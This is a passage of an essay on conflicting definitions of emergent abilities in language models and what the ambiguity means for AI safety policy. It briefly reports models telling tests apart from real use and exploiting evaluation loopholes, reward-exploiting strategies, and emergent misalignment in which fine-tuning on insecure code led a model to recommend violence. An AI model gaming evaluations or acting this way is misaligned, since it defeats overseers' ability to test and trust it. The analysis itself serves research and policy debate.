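The remaining choice is which forecaster matters. If it is the best-informed one, only the developer may be able to say whether an ability in a commercial model is emergent, while choosing the general public would make many well-understood abilities qualify. Chalmers's psychological account makes emergence relative to an observer, so it is compatible with both verdicts as long as the observer is specified. Bedau's definition avoids the problem because it depends on whether a shortcut to the result exists, but it is then no longer about surprise.

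### What counts as training for something

"Trained for" can refer to the training objective, the content of the training data or the developers' purpose, and a model can be trained for addition in one sense but not another. GPT-3's objective was to predict the next token, but its data surely included some arithmetic. Whether OpenAI hoped that it would learn to add is a historical question. Wei's remark that pre-training does not explicitly include few-shot tasks is plausible for the objective but much harder to establish for the data.

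Experiments could test some of this. Researchers could remove every written sum from the training data, retrain the model and test it again, then repeat the process with lessons on how to add removed as well. If accuracy collapsed without the sums, the model had depended on examples. If accuracy survived both removals, the ability would have to come from something more general. Li, Hopkins and colleagues did a simple version of this when they left one of the four opening moves out of Othello-GPT's training games. Such experiments are practical for small models, though the results might not carry over to large ones. Showing what the developers intended requires different evidence, such as their plans from before training and their recorded reasons for including certain data.

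No experiment can determine how similar a text must be to count as training for an ability. Domingues and colleagues used subject to decide which fine-tuning data counted, which makes their verdicts repeatable, but another team could reasonably draw a narrower or wider boundary.

Krakauer and colleagues' definition also has this problem, even though it is mainly about what happens inside a network. They point out that every engineered system has to ignore irrelevant microscopic details, so every such system has the kind of simple high-level description they associate with emergence. People rarely call these systems emergent, because someone designed them to behave as they do. Krakauer and colleagues also suggest that ordinary language may act as a programming language for models. The more information about the world ordinary language contains, the weaker they consider the claims of emergence.

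Suppose two companies train identical networks on identical text, but one chose the text to teach arithmetic and the other chose it for its literary quality. If "trained for" refers to purpose, addition is emergent only in the second company's network, although no test could tell the two networks apart. This result is acceptable if "emergent" describes how much control developers have over their models, but poor if it describes a physical or computational property of the network, as Krakauer and colleagues intend. They would do better to drop the developers' purpose from their criterion and ask only how the training data shaped the mechanism.

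### Whether behaviour alone is evidence

Berti and colleagues write that the definitions "disagree less about what emergence *is* than about where to look for it", which is true of some pairs but not all. Lubana and Krakauer both want a new structure inside the model, but Lubana's team will infer it from several tasks improving together, whereas Krakauer's insists on examining the network. Wei and Bommasani, however, could agree about everything inside the same Othello model and still disagree about whether a representation in it is emergent, because Wei asks whether smaller models lack the representation and Bommasani asks whether anyone explicitly built it.

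The evidence so far is mixed on how much a model's behaviour can reveal about its internal structure. In both Olsson's study of induction heads and Nanda's study of grokking, sudden improvement was associated with a new mechanism, but the mechanism formed at the time of the improvement only in Olsson's study.

A larger study could test how reliably a jump in scores indicates reorganisation. Researchers would choose some abilities whose scores jumped and others whose scores rose smoothly, and look for a compact mechanism behind each. They could use three questions from Berti and colleagues: whether a simple circuit tracks the ability, whether intervening on the circuit changes the behaviour, and whether the circuit makes the remaining details of the weights unnecessary for predicting the behaviour. A jump would be reasonable evidence of reorganisation if compact mechanisms were much more common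 behind the jumps, but not if they were equally common in both groups.

Krakauer and colleagues admit that they have no theory of which tasks need a new internal organisation and which a model can master just by getting larger. Without such a theory, researchers can choose the abilities most worth examining only by guesswork or by their scores, so behaviour matters even when the aim is to find mechanisms.

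The remaining choice is whether "emergent" should describe the behaviour or the mechanism that produces it. A benchmark with suitable metrics and enough models can be sufficient evidence that a behaviour is emergent, but it can only suggest where to look for an emergent mechanism. A paper that states which it means may still misjudge its evidence, but readers will know what evidence to ask for.

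## Why no shared definition has formed

The field may already have a shared definition, the one from Wei and colleagues. Berti and colleagues call it the most used in the academic literature. The review *Emergence* reports that Wei's paper had more than 5,500 citations about four years after publication. If most people who cite the paper also use its definition, the other definitions are minority proposals and there is little disagreement to explain.

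### Whether Wei's definition is a working consensus

Berti's team cites three papers to support the claim about usage, one each from Ganguli's, Schaeffer's and Lu's teams. None of the three keeps to Wei's one-sentence definition. Ganguli's paper is older than Wei's, which cites it. Schaeffer's team requires sharpness and unpredictability, which Wei's sentence doesn't mention. Lu's team defines an emergent ability as one that a model has without explicit training on the task.

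More recent papers also cite Wei for the claim that abilities appear abruptly, which his team's definition leaves out. Steele and Katz (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models*, credit Wei's team with documenting "capabilities that appear abruptly at certain scales rather than improving gradually". A few paragraphs later, they use the verb in its everyday sense when they write that systems of several cooperating models "have emerged" as a powerful approach. They also mention "emergent social behaviors" in such systems, where the word refers to interaction between models, not their size.

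These papers are examples rather than a random sample, and papers that use the definition exactly as written are less likely to attract comment. Someone could draw 200 of the 5,500 citing papers at random, record how each one defines emergence, and estimate to within about seven percentage points what share add abruptness as a requirement.

Most of the additions bring the definition closer to the flat curve and steep rise that Wei's team described when explaining it. Many authors may therefore share a picture of emergence without sharing a definition. The picture is enough for a related-work section, but they can still disagree about whether an ability that arrived gradually counts as emergent.

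### What researchers say when asked

Researchers may cite one definition of emergence but understand the word differently. *Facts on LLMs*, a set of lecture slides by Rogers (2025), reports a survey of 220 researchers and doctoral students in natural language processing. Most did not believe in emergence, and most took the word to mean roughly the same as generalisation. In a July 2024 social media post, Rogers wrote that the most common sense of "emergent properties" in her polls was properties "not backed by training data".

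The most common understanding of emergence seems to be a strict version of Bommasani's definition, while the most cited definition is Wei's. This difference is the best evidence against a working consensus.

The polls may be biased, because Rogers also asks her lecture audiences for their opinions. If the 220 respondents came from such audiences, they had chosen to hear a prominent critic of the idea. Their disbelief is also hard to interpret, because a researcher who defines emergence as going beyond the training data may reject it and still accept that the largest GPT-3 could add when the smaller versions couldn't.

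A survey about another disputed word, "intelligence", suggests that many published definitions of a word don't prove that researchers disagree about it. In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) drew on a list of 72 definitions and other literature to choose ten criteria for intelligence. They gave each a short explanation and asked researchers from several fields which ones mattered to them. Of the 303 people who finished the survey, about 86% chose generalisation, 83% adaptability and 83% reasoning. The choices hardly varied with field, occupation or career stage.

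The respondents agreed much less about whether current systems meet these criteria. For each of the three, between 54% and 59% said that current systems lack it. If emergence is similar, researchers might agree on its main elements when shown a list and still disagree about whether a particular model shows it.

The agreement may also be weaker than it looks. Ticking "generalisation" as relevant is easier than accepting a definition, and respondents could tick as many criteria as they liked. Another 86 people gave only partial answers, and many of them stopped just after the questions about their background. Højer and colleagues suspect that even people interested enough to volunteer found it hard to specify what they meant by intelligence. If so, the complete responses leave out some of the people whose views were least settled.

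### Inherited meanings

When machine learning researchers adopted the word "emergence", philosophers and physicists had already given it several meanings, including weak and strong emergence, without reconciling them. Steinhardt took his definition from the physicist Philip Anderson, and Krakauer's team took its criterion from the physics of fluids and other large systems.

These old disagreements are probably not the main cause, because hardly any machine learning researchers argue about whether a property is deducible in principle, or whether simulation is the only way to discover it. They argue about training data, model sizes and metrics, which Lewes and Chalmers had no reason to discuss.

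Writers from the older tradition also disagree with each other about the new usage. The review *Emergence* credits Wei's paper with making the comparison to a phase transition "concrete and rigorous", whereas Krakauer and colleagues doubt the comparison. The review also uses "phase transition" for two different changes. It first says that the field seemed to undergo one when ChatGPT appeared with capabilities that some people had thought a decade away, and then applies the idea to changes in models' scores as the models grow. The first was a change in what people knew about language models, and it could have happened even if the models had improved smoothly.

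The history of the word "emergence" explains why several definitions were available, but not why researchers haven't settled on one. Other sciences have inherited ambiguous words and agreed on a technical meaning for them. "Work" had many meanings before physicists defined it in terms of force and distance, and the everyday meanings cause them no trouble.

### A citation trail

Citation can change a word's meaning when an author cites a finding under a name that the original paper did not use. In an early case in machine learning, Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt wrote in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) that machine learning systems often show properties of self-organising systems, such as "spontaneously emergent capabilities". They cited Brown and colleagues' paper on GPT-3 and *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), by Caron and colleagues.

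The GPT-3 paper reports that larger versions of the model did better at many tasks, and describes the model as developing skills during training, but it does not call these abilities emergent or define the term. Its results fit several later definitions of emergence, so other papers can fairly cite it as evidence that emergent abilities exist, but not as a source for what "emergent" means.

Caron and colleagues use the word "emerge" mostly as an ordinary verb. They trained networks on images without labels and found that the networks' internal features contained information about objects' outlines. This information did not "emerge as clearly" in networks of the same type trained with labels, or in an older type of network. Since nobody had labelled the outlines, the result fits Bommasani's definition well, and the paper has some connection to emergence in a technical sense. The result fits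 "spontaneously" less well. Caron's team also found that their features were good at classifying images by similarity, but this performance emerged only when they combined certain components of the training method.

The two papers therefore support different claims, Brown's about what happens as a model grows and Caron's about what happens when researchers change the type of training and the type of network. A definition of emergence that covered both would have to be very broad.

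Steinhardt published his own definition about four months later. Wei's team narrowed it, and later authors again treated abruptness as part of it. They did so partly through careless citation, but also because Wei's own explanation of the definition describes an abrupt rise.

### Surprise and the observer

Some disagreement is unavoidable if emergence means surprise, because what surprises one person may not surprise another. The physicist James Crutchfield gave a precise version of this argument in *The Calculi of Emergence* (1994). He called detecting the emergence of complexity "inherently subjective", by which he meant that what an observer finds ordered or random depends on how much data, memory and time she has. It depends even more on the class of models she uses to describe the data.

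For example, suppose two observers study the same long string of opening and closing brackets, in which every bracket has a partner. One observer's models can distinguish only a fixed number of situations, so this observer needs a bigger model each time the brackets nest more deeply, and may conclude that the string has no simple rule. The other observer's models include a counter, so this observer can write the rule down at once: the count rises by one for each opening bracket, falls by one for each closing bracket, never goes below zero and finishes at zero.

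Forecasts of GPT-3's performance on three-digit addition also depend on the observer. Adding one data point, from the 13-billion-parameter model, and fitting an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line turned a large underestimate into an overestimate.

Rogers (2024), in *Large Language Models and Factuality*, adds knowledge of the training data to what an observer can use to predict a model's abilities. She argues that a model's performance is predictable if and only if the model has enough capacity and people know that its training data overlap with the test. The "only if" seems too strong, because Snell's team fine-tuned weaker models to forecast when scores would begin to rise, without comparing the training data with the test. But a developer who knows what is in the training data can anticipate some abilities that will surprise everyone else.

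Dependence on an observer can explain only part of the disagreement, because most of the definitions don't require unpredictability. Bommasani and Wei would still disagree about the board representation in Othello-GPT even if nothing had surprised anyone. A definition can also depend on an observer and still be shared. Astronomers describe some stars as visible to the naked eye, which works because everybody knows roughly what an unaided eye can see. Machine learning has no comparable standard, such as an agreed forecaster with a fixed set of smaller models and a fixed method of extrapolation.

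Crutchfield also described intrinsic emergence, in which the system itself uses the pattern that has formed, so no outside observer is needed. Traders in a market, for example, act on the prices that their own trades produce. Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board may be another example, since editing it changes the moves the model predicts. A definition based on intrinsic emergence would depend on what happens inside the network rather than on what people expect.

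### What outsiders cannot check

Researchers outside the companies that build the largest models often lack the evidence to decide whether an ability is emergent. They usually can't search the training data, as Rogers and Luccioni pointed out, and they can't test models of sizes that nobody trained, such as a GPT-3 between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Krakauer and colleagues add that the mechanisms behind an ability are typically unknown, so it is hard to tell a general ability from memorised examples or shortcuts that work only on the test. They report that several abilities cited as emergent later proved neither general nor robust.

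Complete access to a model's training data would show what the model was trained on, but researchers would still have to agree on what must be missing from that data for an ability to count as emergent. Rogers illustrates this with GPT-3's ability to translate. She asks which materials would have to be missing before anyone called the ability emergent: lists of words, lists of words with their translations, the same texts in two languages, or any French at all. If only the parallel texts have to be missing, a model that learned from bilingual word lists could qualify. If all the French has to be missing, the model would have had no chance to learn the language, so translation from French could probably never be emergent.

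Secrecy about commercial models can't be the main reason that the definitions conflict, because the definitions from Bommasani and Wei also conflict over Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board. Researchers have the access to Othello-GPT that they lack for commercial models. They know every game in its training data, can retrain it at several sizes with little compute, and can edit its board representation.

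A lack of evidence may help definitions of emergence survive. A definition would lose supporters if applying it to a well-known model produced an absurd result, but while the evidence needed to apply it is missing, authors can keep it without finding out what it would commit them to.

### Different purposes and no referee

The definitions differ partly because researchers use the word for different purposes. Steinhardt and Wei wanted to know when extrapolation from smaller models fails, so they compared models of different sizes. Krakauer and colleagues wanted to explain how a network does what it does, so they required a mechanism. Hendrycks and colleagues used the unpredictability of new capabilities as a reason for more safety research. A broad definition suits a warning, because missing a dangerous ability is worse than raising a false alarm. A forecaster needs a definition she can apply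 to a table of scores, whereas someone who wants an explanation may be willing to spend months studying a single network.

Differences in purpose account for the pattern of disagreement better than the other explanations do, since most definitions contain the element that their authors' purpose calls for. Steinhardt is an exception, because he was interested in forecasting but his definition does not require unpredictability. The explanation also risks being circular if an author's purpose is inferred from the definition it is supposed to explain.

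The survey on intelligence provides some independent evidence that researchers' purposes affect how they use a term. Højer and colleagues found that the 16.2% of respondents who considered developing intelligent systems one of their research goals were more likely than the others to call current systems intelligent. Their goal may have influenced how they applied the word, or people who already thought the systems intelligent may have been drawn to that goal.

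People with different purposes can still come to share a definition if an organisation imposes one. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted for a definition of a planet that excluded Pluto. No organisation sets the vocabulary of machine learning in this way. Rogers is a co-editor-in-chief of ACL Rolling Review, which manages peer review for the main conferences on natural language processing. In January 2025 she announced clarified rules for papers in the field, which forbid abuse of font sizes in figures and tables and put the limitations section after the conclusion. She can only make requests about terminology, and in her lecture slides she urges researchers to be more careful with their terms and to label hypotheses as hypotheses.

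Authors also have little to gain from precision. Rogers remarks that the sense of "emergent" with the least evidence behind it gets the most headlines. This is only one researcher's impression, but the citations of Wei's paper are consistent with it. The paper became one of the best known in the field despite any confusion caused by the two versions of its definition. Writing "three-digit addition improved between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters" would be clearer than writing "addition emerged", but would probably attract fewer readers.

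### Yudkowsky's objection

Papers may also lack a shared definition because the word "emergence" does not refer to anything definite. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, made a similar argument in *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), long before there were capable language models.

Yudkowsky accepted saying that one thing emerges from another if a specific account of how it does so follows, but he objected to treating "emergence" as that account. Someone who hears that intelligence is an emergent product of neurons may feel that the mystery has gone, but she can't predict anything new about intelligence. The word also excludes too little, because everything larger than a fundamental particle arises from smaller things. Yudkowsky proposed two tests for a sentence that contains "emergent", which are to delete the word or to replace it with "magical". If the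 sentence is just as informative afterwards, the word added no information.

Many readers replied that he had attacked a use of the word that was rare outside philosophy. In their view, "emergent" describes a phenomenon and isn't meant to explain it, much as "chaotic" describes the weather. Some also gave examples of what the word rules out. People once thought that the queen directed a bee colony, and calling the colony's order emergent denies that any bee is in charge. Calling the order in a society emergent likewise denies that somebody planned it.

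One reader offered a formula. Let K stand for the length of the shortest complete description of something, and let M be a system made of n identical parts C. The system is emergent if a simpler object M′ approximates it well and

K(M′) ≪ n × K(C),

which means that the approximation takes far less space to describe than all the parts listed one by one. This anticipates the idea of coarse-graining that Krakauer's team later applied to language models, although the parts of a trained network are not identical.

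Yudkowsky answered that it was suspicious for so many people to find the concept of emergence useful while defining it differently. He also asked whether emergence was a property of the thing itself or of someone's view of it, and if of the view, whether it described knowledge or ignorance. Other readers pointed out that people also define "intelligence" and "cause" differently, and that this doesn't make those concepts useless.

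His deletion test is still a good way to separate useful sentences about language models from empty ones. Deleting "emergent" from "Three-digit addition is an emergent ability of GPT-3" loses information, because on Wei's definition the word means that the smaller versions could not add. Deleting "because of emergence" from "The model can add because of emergence" loses nothing, because the phrase doesn't explain the ability. Some papers come close to this empty use. Rogers quotes one that expresses hope that the "emergence capabilities" of language models will help with analysing descriptions of events, as if emergence were a faculty that a model could apply to a new problem.

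Papers can also define large language models and emergent abilities in terms of each other. Luccioni and Rogers (2023), in *Mind your Language (Model)*, complain that the field has no working definition of a large language model. *Large Language Models: A Survey* (Minaee et al., 2024) distinguishes large language models from smaller ones partly by their emergent abilities, but Wei's paper defines emergent abilities as those that only larger models have.

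Yudkowsky's objection refutes claims that emergence explains an ability, but it doesn't refute the definitions from Wei, Du or Krakauer, each of which rules out some cases. His remark that the disagreement is suspicious is weaker, since people with different purposes would produce several definitions even if all of them were useful.

### One definition or several

Havlík denies that the definitions compete. He regards sudden improvement with scale, delayed generalisation during training (grokking) and the rest as partial aspects of one general emergent behaviour. Grokking, for example, depends on the training process rather than the size of the network. He cites Li and colleagues, who found something similar in the pre-training of a large language model, where generalisation arrived at different times for different subjects, often well after the training loss had stopped improving.

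Havlík's common source for emergence, the complexity of a deep network, can't determine whether a particular ability is emergent, because nearly every network has it. By contrast, doctors can treat a fever and a rash as signs of one disease, even though some patients have only one of them, because they have identified a cause that the patients share. And if an ability meets Wei's definition but not Bommasani's, calling both definitions aspects of emergence doesn't resolve the disagreement.

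A stronger case for several definitions comes from biology. Biologists have used several definitions of a species for decades. One depends on whether organisms can interbreed, so it doesn't work for fossils or for bacteria that reproduce by dividing. Others depend on ancestry or physical form. Biologists pick the one that suits the organisms and the question. Researchers who study emergence could do the same, using Wei's definition to compare models in one family, Bommasani's to ask what developers intended, and Krakauer's to study mechanisms. A single definition would have to leave out at least one of these subjects or be too broad to be of much use in studying any of them.

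Having several definitions causes trouble mainly when people mistake evidence about one for evidence about another. Schaeffer's results about metrics count against abruptness, but a reader who takes "emergent" to mean "not trained for" may think they show that all of a model's abilities come from its training data. Biologists reduce this risk by naming the species concept they are using. In machine learning, authors can often use a plainer term. Rogers suggests "training dynamics" for properties that appear during training, and an author who has found only a steep curve can describe it that way.

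## What the disagreement does to statements about AI safety

Policy papers on AI have used "emergent" in more than one sense, sometimes within a few pages. Policymakers are less likely than researchers to notice the change, but they have more reason to care because the sense affects what a developer or regulator ought to do.

### From research papers to policy papers

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed safety standards, reporting duties and possibly licences for "frontier AI". It defines frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks, a law firm and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. One of their reasons for regulation is that dangerous capabilities can arise without anyone predicting or noticing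 them, which they call the Unexpected Capabilities Problem.

In the paper's subtitle, "emerging risks" means only new risks. Later, Anderljung and colleagues explain why their definition leaves out narrow models, such as one built to find toxic molecules. They write that frontier models could have "dangerous, emergent capabilities", whereas the harms of a narrow model are intended or at least foreseen. Here "emergent" seems to mean unintended and unforeseen, which is close to Bommasani's definition. In an appendix on scaling laws, it refers to performance on a task that increases unexpectedly as models grow, which is closer to Wei's.

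Anderljung and colleagues give several reasons to expect surprises from AI models. Performance on a specific task can improve suddenly with size, which they illustrate with a chart from Wei's paper. There are too many possible tasks to test them all. After release, customers can fine-tune a model, connect it to tools such as search engines or discover prompts that make it reason better. Models may also behave differently in tests than in use. Only the sudden improvement with size depends on Wei's definition, since a model that gains an ability from a new prompt hasn't grown. Most of this case for regulation would therefore hold even if Schaeffer's team were right about every reported jump.

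They do not think Schaeffer's team was right about every jump. Like Wei, they reply that all-or-nothing outcomes are often the ones that matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. They also doubt that anyone can choose the right continuous metric in advance. A wrong answer to a math problem might count as nearly right because the number is close, or because the model made one mistake, such as multiplying instead of dividing. These two scoring rules could lead to different forecasts.

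Their recommendations assume a weaker kind of unpredictability than Wei's wording suggests. They ask developers to predict a new model's capabilities before training it, partly from experiments on small versions, which would be pointless if small models gave no evidence about the dangerous abilities of large ones. Their argument requires only that such forecasts be unreliable, and the forecasting studies support that.

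Anderljung also co-authored *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), on whether developers should let anyone download their models. It defines emergent abilities as features or behaviours that are unexpected, unintended, absent from smaller precursors and not explicitly programmed. This definition combines Bommasani's with Wei's and adds surprise. "Not explicitly programmed" excludes almost nothing, because developers don't program any of a language model's skills line by line. The other conditions make the definition too narrow for a safety warning. If a company wants its next model to find flaws in software and correctly expects it to succeed, that ability is not emergent by this definition, however dangerous it is.

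Seger and colleagues add that an emergent ability can lie latent in a model until a clever prompt or a connection to other software brings it out. But an ability latent in a large model may also be latent in a small one. Testers would have to try the same prompts and software on both models before calling the ability absent from the small one.

The passage appears in a discussion of the benefits of open release. Nobody knows everything a new model can do, so it helps if many outsiders examine it. Elsewhere in the paper, the same uncertainty counts against open release, because people have often discovered capabilities only after a model was in use, and a developer cannot recall a model that others have already downloaded. Both arguments are reasonable, and neither depends on abilities appearing suddenly as models get larger. A policymaker who learns only that a model may have emergent abilities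 therefore has no reason yet to favor or oppose open release.

CSET's explainer handles the word more carefully. It keeps the two main senses apart and uses an example to show how Wei's one-sentence definition differs from the explanation that follows it. A professional basketball player fits the one-sentence definition because he has abilities he lacked at age five. But he acquired them through many small improvements, and Wei's team would not call such a gradual change emergence. Even so, the explainer describes Schaeffer's result as one about three-digit addition, when his team's sums had four digits.

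### The letter to NIST

In December 2023, six members of the US House Science Committee, from both parties, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology about the scientific merit of AI safety research. According to CSET, the letter described Wei's paper as "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis" because of Schaeffer's paper. The quoted words name neither paper, so CSET's account needs to be checked against the letter's footnotes.

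In February 2024, Oduro, Metcalf and colleagues cited the letter in *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* to make the broader point that methods for AI safety, and claims about AI itself, are contested and lack scientific validity. They concluded that NIST should build consensus on methods with a sound empirical basis. Some commentators have presented the letter as an example of policymakers worrying about emergence, which is nearly the opposite of CSET's account.

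If the committee did mean Wei's paper, "debunked" was too strong, because Schaeffer's team disputed only some of the reported abilities. CSET notes that Wei's team had warned in its paper that all-or-nothing metrics could make many small improvements look like emergence. A fair summary for NIST would have been that some of the jumps depend on how researchers score the answers, and that this doesn't settle whether anyone can forecast dangerous abilities.

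### Current reports and rules

More recent policy documents often describe the danger in other terms. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI, with guidance from more than 100 experts. It concentrates on "emerging risks", which it defines as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. An emerging risk need not involve an emergent ability. For example, the report covers cyberattacks, and a model that helps with an attack may be using programming skills that its developer trained on purpose. The executive summary also uses "emerge" in its everyday sense when it describes evidence about risks as "slow to emerge".

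Bengio and colleagues give a reason for surprise that does not depend on a threshold in size. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so before release testers could miss a dangerous capability that is already present. Training a series of slightly larger models would not solve this problem, because testers might miss the capability in each of them for the same reason.

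Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes the same document's more general statement that it is often difficult to predict how models acquire new capabilities, "even for developers". This is clearer than calling the capabilities emergent, because it specifies who has difficulty making the predictions.

The EU's AI Act relies partly on a threshold in training computation. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues had used a threshold ten times as high as an example, and estimated that reaching it would cost about $100 million or more in computation alone.

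A threshold such as 10²⁵ operations identifies which developers must take extra precautions, not the point at which dangerous abilities begin. Its main advantage is that developers know before training whether the rule will apply. Its drawback, as Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge, is that better algorithms let later models do more with the same computation. In a statement among artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, people who drafted the EU's detailed guidance on safety wrote that the threshold may have been appropriate when it covered only a handful of models, but might not remain so. They had assumed that the duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, because the Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

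That guidance is the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Bengio chaired one of its working groups and Anderljung was a vice-chair of another. Elizabeth Seger and Rishi Bommasani, who each led an earlier paper that defined emergence, later joined the writing group for the 2026 international report. These links suggest that the people who wrote the newer documents knew the older arguments, but not that they adopted anyone's definition.

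According to CSET, the code requires companies to always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber operations; and harmful manipulation. These duties do not depend on how a capability arose, so the dispute over definitions is irrelevant to a large part of the law. For example, a company has to assess the cyber risk whether it trained the model to find software flaws or discovered the skill by accident, and whether the skill developed gradually or abruptly.

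The code also calls for companies to look for systemic risks beyond those four. Surprise matters again here, because nobody can set a threshold for a capability that nobody has thought of. To find such risks, companies must examine a model's propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do, for example through access to tools) as well as its capabilities. According to the law firm BCLP, the code's examples of capabilities include evading human oversight, and its examples of propensities include lawlessness and discriminatory bias.

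By Bengio and colleagues' count, 12 companies published or updated their own safety frameworks in 2025. Anthropic's 2023 policy, as Seger and colleagues quote it, is an early example of a framework that defines a threshold by risk. A model reached the policy's third safety level if it showed low-level autonomous capabilities, or if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with having no language model. Testers can investigate whether a model meets these conditions without deciding whether anything has emerged. They still have to choose how large an increase is "substantial", much as users of Alpay and Alakkad's formula have to choose τ.

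### Inferring danger from surprise

Calling an ability emergent can make it sound as if something has gone wrong. The television programme *60 Minutes* said that some AI systems were "teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have", a claim CSET cites as an exaggeration. No scientific definition of emergence involves a model teaching itself. Developers choose the training procedure and the data, and unexpected skills come from the same procedure as expected ones.

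In 2023, more than 1,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments. It described a race to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". Stanford HAI, which quotes the letter, says the underlying fear is that a larger model might turn out to be an unpredictable and "potentially malevolent" actor. Malevolence is a separate claim about what the model would tend to do, and an unexpected ability to translate Persian is not evidence for it.

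An ability nobody trained for can develop gradually. Few-shot learning, for example, was already faintly present in GPT-2. A sudden change in an ability also need not be dangerous, and an ability its developers expect can still be, as when a company deliberately trains a model to break into computers, which could endanger other people.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper about catastrophic risks, handles this well. It uses "emergent" for strategies that designers did not explicitly encode or anticipate, "without assuming an abrupt capability transition or a new form of agency". It then gives the rule

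unexpected strategy ⇏ unacceptable outcome,

where the crossed arrow means "does not imply". An unfamiliar strategy may do what the designers wanted in a way they hadn't considered. It may also earn a high score by exploiting something they left out of the rules. Someone has to investigate which of these has happened, and even the second does not prove that the system has acquired a goal of its own.

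Unexpected behavior can still be harmful, as emergent misalignment was. The surprise was a good reason to investigate, but the evidence of harm came from the model's answers, which recommended violence.

### Inferring safety from smooth curves

Schaeffer's paper led to the opposite mistake. Stanford HAI concluded in its article on the study, under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable", that "We don't need to worry about accidentally stumbling onto" artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work). Schaeffer told the institute that AGI might have huge consequences but that "we should be able to see it coming".

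The study does not support such a broad conclusion. CSET points out that researchers developed the smoother metrics only after they had seen the jumps. To predict a dangerous ability, someone would have to find such a metric beforehand and work out which value indicates danger.

CSET's example of a hard case is an experiment by the research organisation RAND. Groups of researchers, some with access to a language model and some without, spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans for biological attacks. The models of the time did not seem to help. There is no obvious continuous metric that would have predicted the size at which a model would start to help, and such experiments are too slow to repeat for every new version. For GPT-4, they took almost a year after release to develop and carry out.

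Past forecasts are also a reason for caution. In forecasting competitions that Steinhardt ran with real money at stake, forecasters in 2021 greatly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tasks by 2022, although their 2022 predictions for the following year were much more accurate. The 2021 forecasts were wrong whether or not the improvement was smooth.

Harm can also rise steeply for the same reason that exact match does. If a cyberattack requires success at ten independent steps, raising a model's chance of success at each step from 70% to 90% raises its chance of completing the attack from about 3% to 35%. Counting the successful steps would give an early warning.

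Stanford HAI's article also mixes two definitions. It quotes Schaeffer as saying he has no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts", which is the older idea of emergence. But his experiments compared large models with small ones, so they could not show whether a network as a whole does things that its individual neurons cannot.

### One warning, several instructions

"Dangerous capabilities may emerge" is a typical warning. Suppose the capability is finding and exploiting flaws in software. What a developer should do about it depends on what "emerge" means.

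The definitions above concern single models, but many products now combine several. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines emergent behaviours as those that a system of interacting parts exhibits but no part exhibits when viewed individually. Its example is a termite colony. The colony's behaviour is easy to predict if one treats it as having the goal of building a mound, although it may be unreasonable to attribute that goal to any one termite. The parts can also be AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. When a report calls the joint behaviour of several agents emergent, this may mean that no agent could have done it alone, or only that nobody told them to cooperate.

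| Whose definition | What the warning means | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and colleagues | The model may learn to exploit flaws although nobody set out to teach it | Audit the training data and test for skills nobody asked for |
| Wei and colleagues, one sentence | A larger model may have the skill although smaller ones lack it | Increase size in smaller steps and test each model |
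| Schaeffer and colleagues | The skill may appear abruptly, at a size nobody could foresee | Use finer metrics and more attempts, and record forecasts |
| Du and colleagues | The skill may appear once the pre-training loss is low enough | Test saved copies of the model throughout training |
| Lubana and colleagues | Several related skills may improve together | When one improves, retest the others |
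| Krakauer and colleagues | The network may form a new internal mechanism for the skill | Inspect the network for such a mechanism |
| *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* | A group of agents may carry out attacks that none could alone | Test the agents together |

Scaling up in smaller steps takes more computation because developers must train intermediate models. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that standards could limit how much more computation a new model may use than the largest model known to be safe, with an allowance for more efficient algorithms. Suppose that the largest model known to be safe used 10²⁵ operations and a developer wants to use 100 times as many, 10²⁷. One intermediate model at 10²⁶ would add 10% to the computation needed for the final model but leave two tenfold jumps. Three evenly spaced intermediate models would add about 45% and reduce each jump to about 3.2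 times, which is within the range of Snell's best forecasts from models that scored at chance.

If abilities depend on the loss, as Du's definition implies, a developer could use less compute by training only the large model, saving copies along the way and testing those. Anderljung and colleagues also recommend more frequent checks during training. This method works only if a half-trained large model has the same abilities as a smaller, fully trained model with the same loss. Du's experiments support this for a dozen benchmarks, none of which tested hacking.

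Finer metrics require many more attempts. If a model can exploit a flaw once in 1,000 attempts, a test with 100 attempts has about a 90% chance of recording no success. The developer would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. That is practical when a computer can check whether the attack worked, but not when experts must spend days judging each plan for a biological weapon.

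An audit of the data might show where the skill came from, but it is less useful as a safeguard, because a model can learn to exploit software partly from ordinary programming lessons, which the developer has good reasons to keep. Fine-tuning data are easier to inspect. Seger and colleagues note that a company that lets customers fine-tune a model through its own servers can examine the data they submit, whereas nobody can do this for a model that people run on their own computers. Even a careful inspection may miss a problem. The data behind emergent misalignment consisted of insecure code, so a search for violent text would have found nothing.

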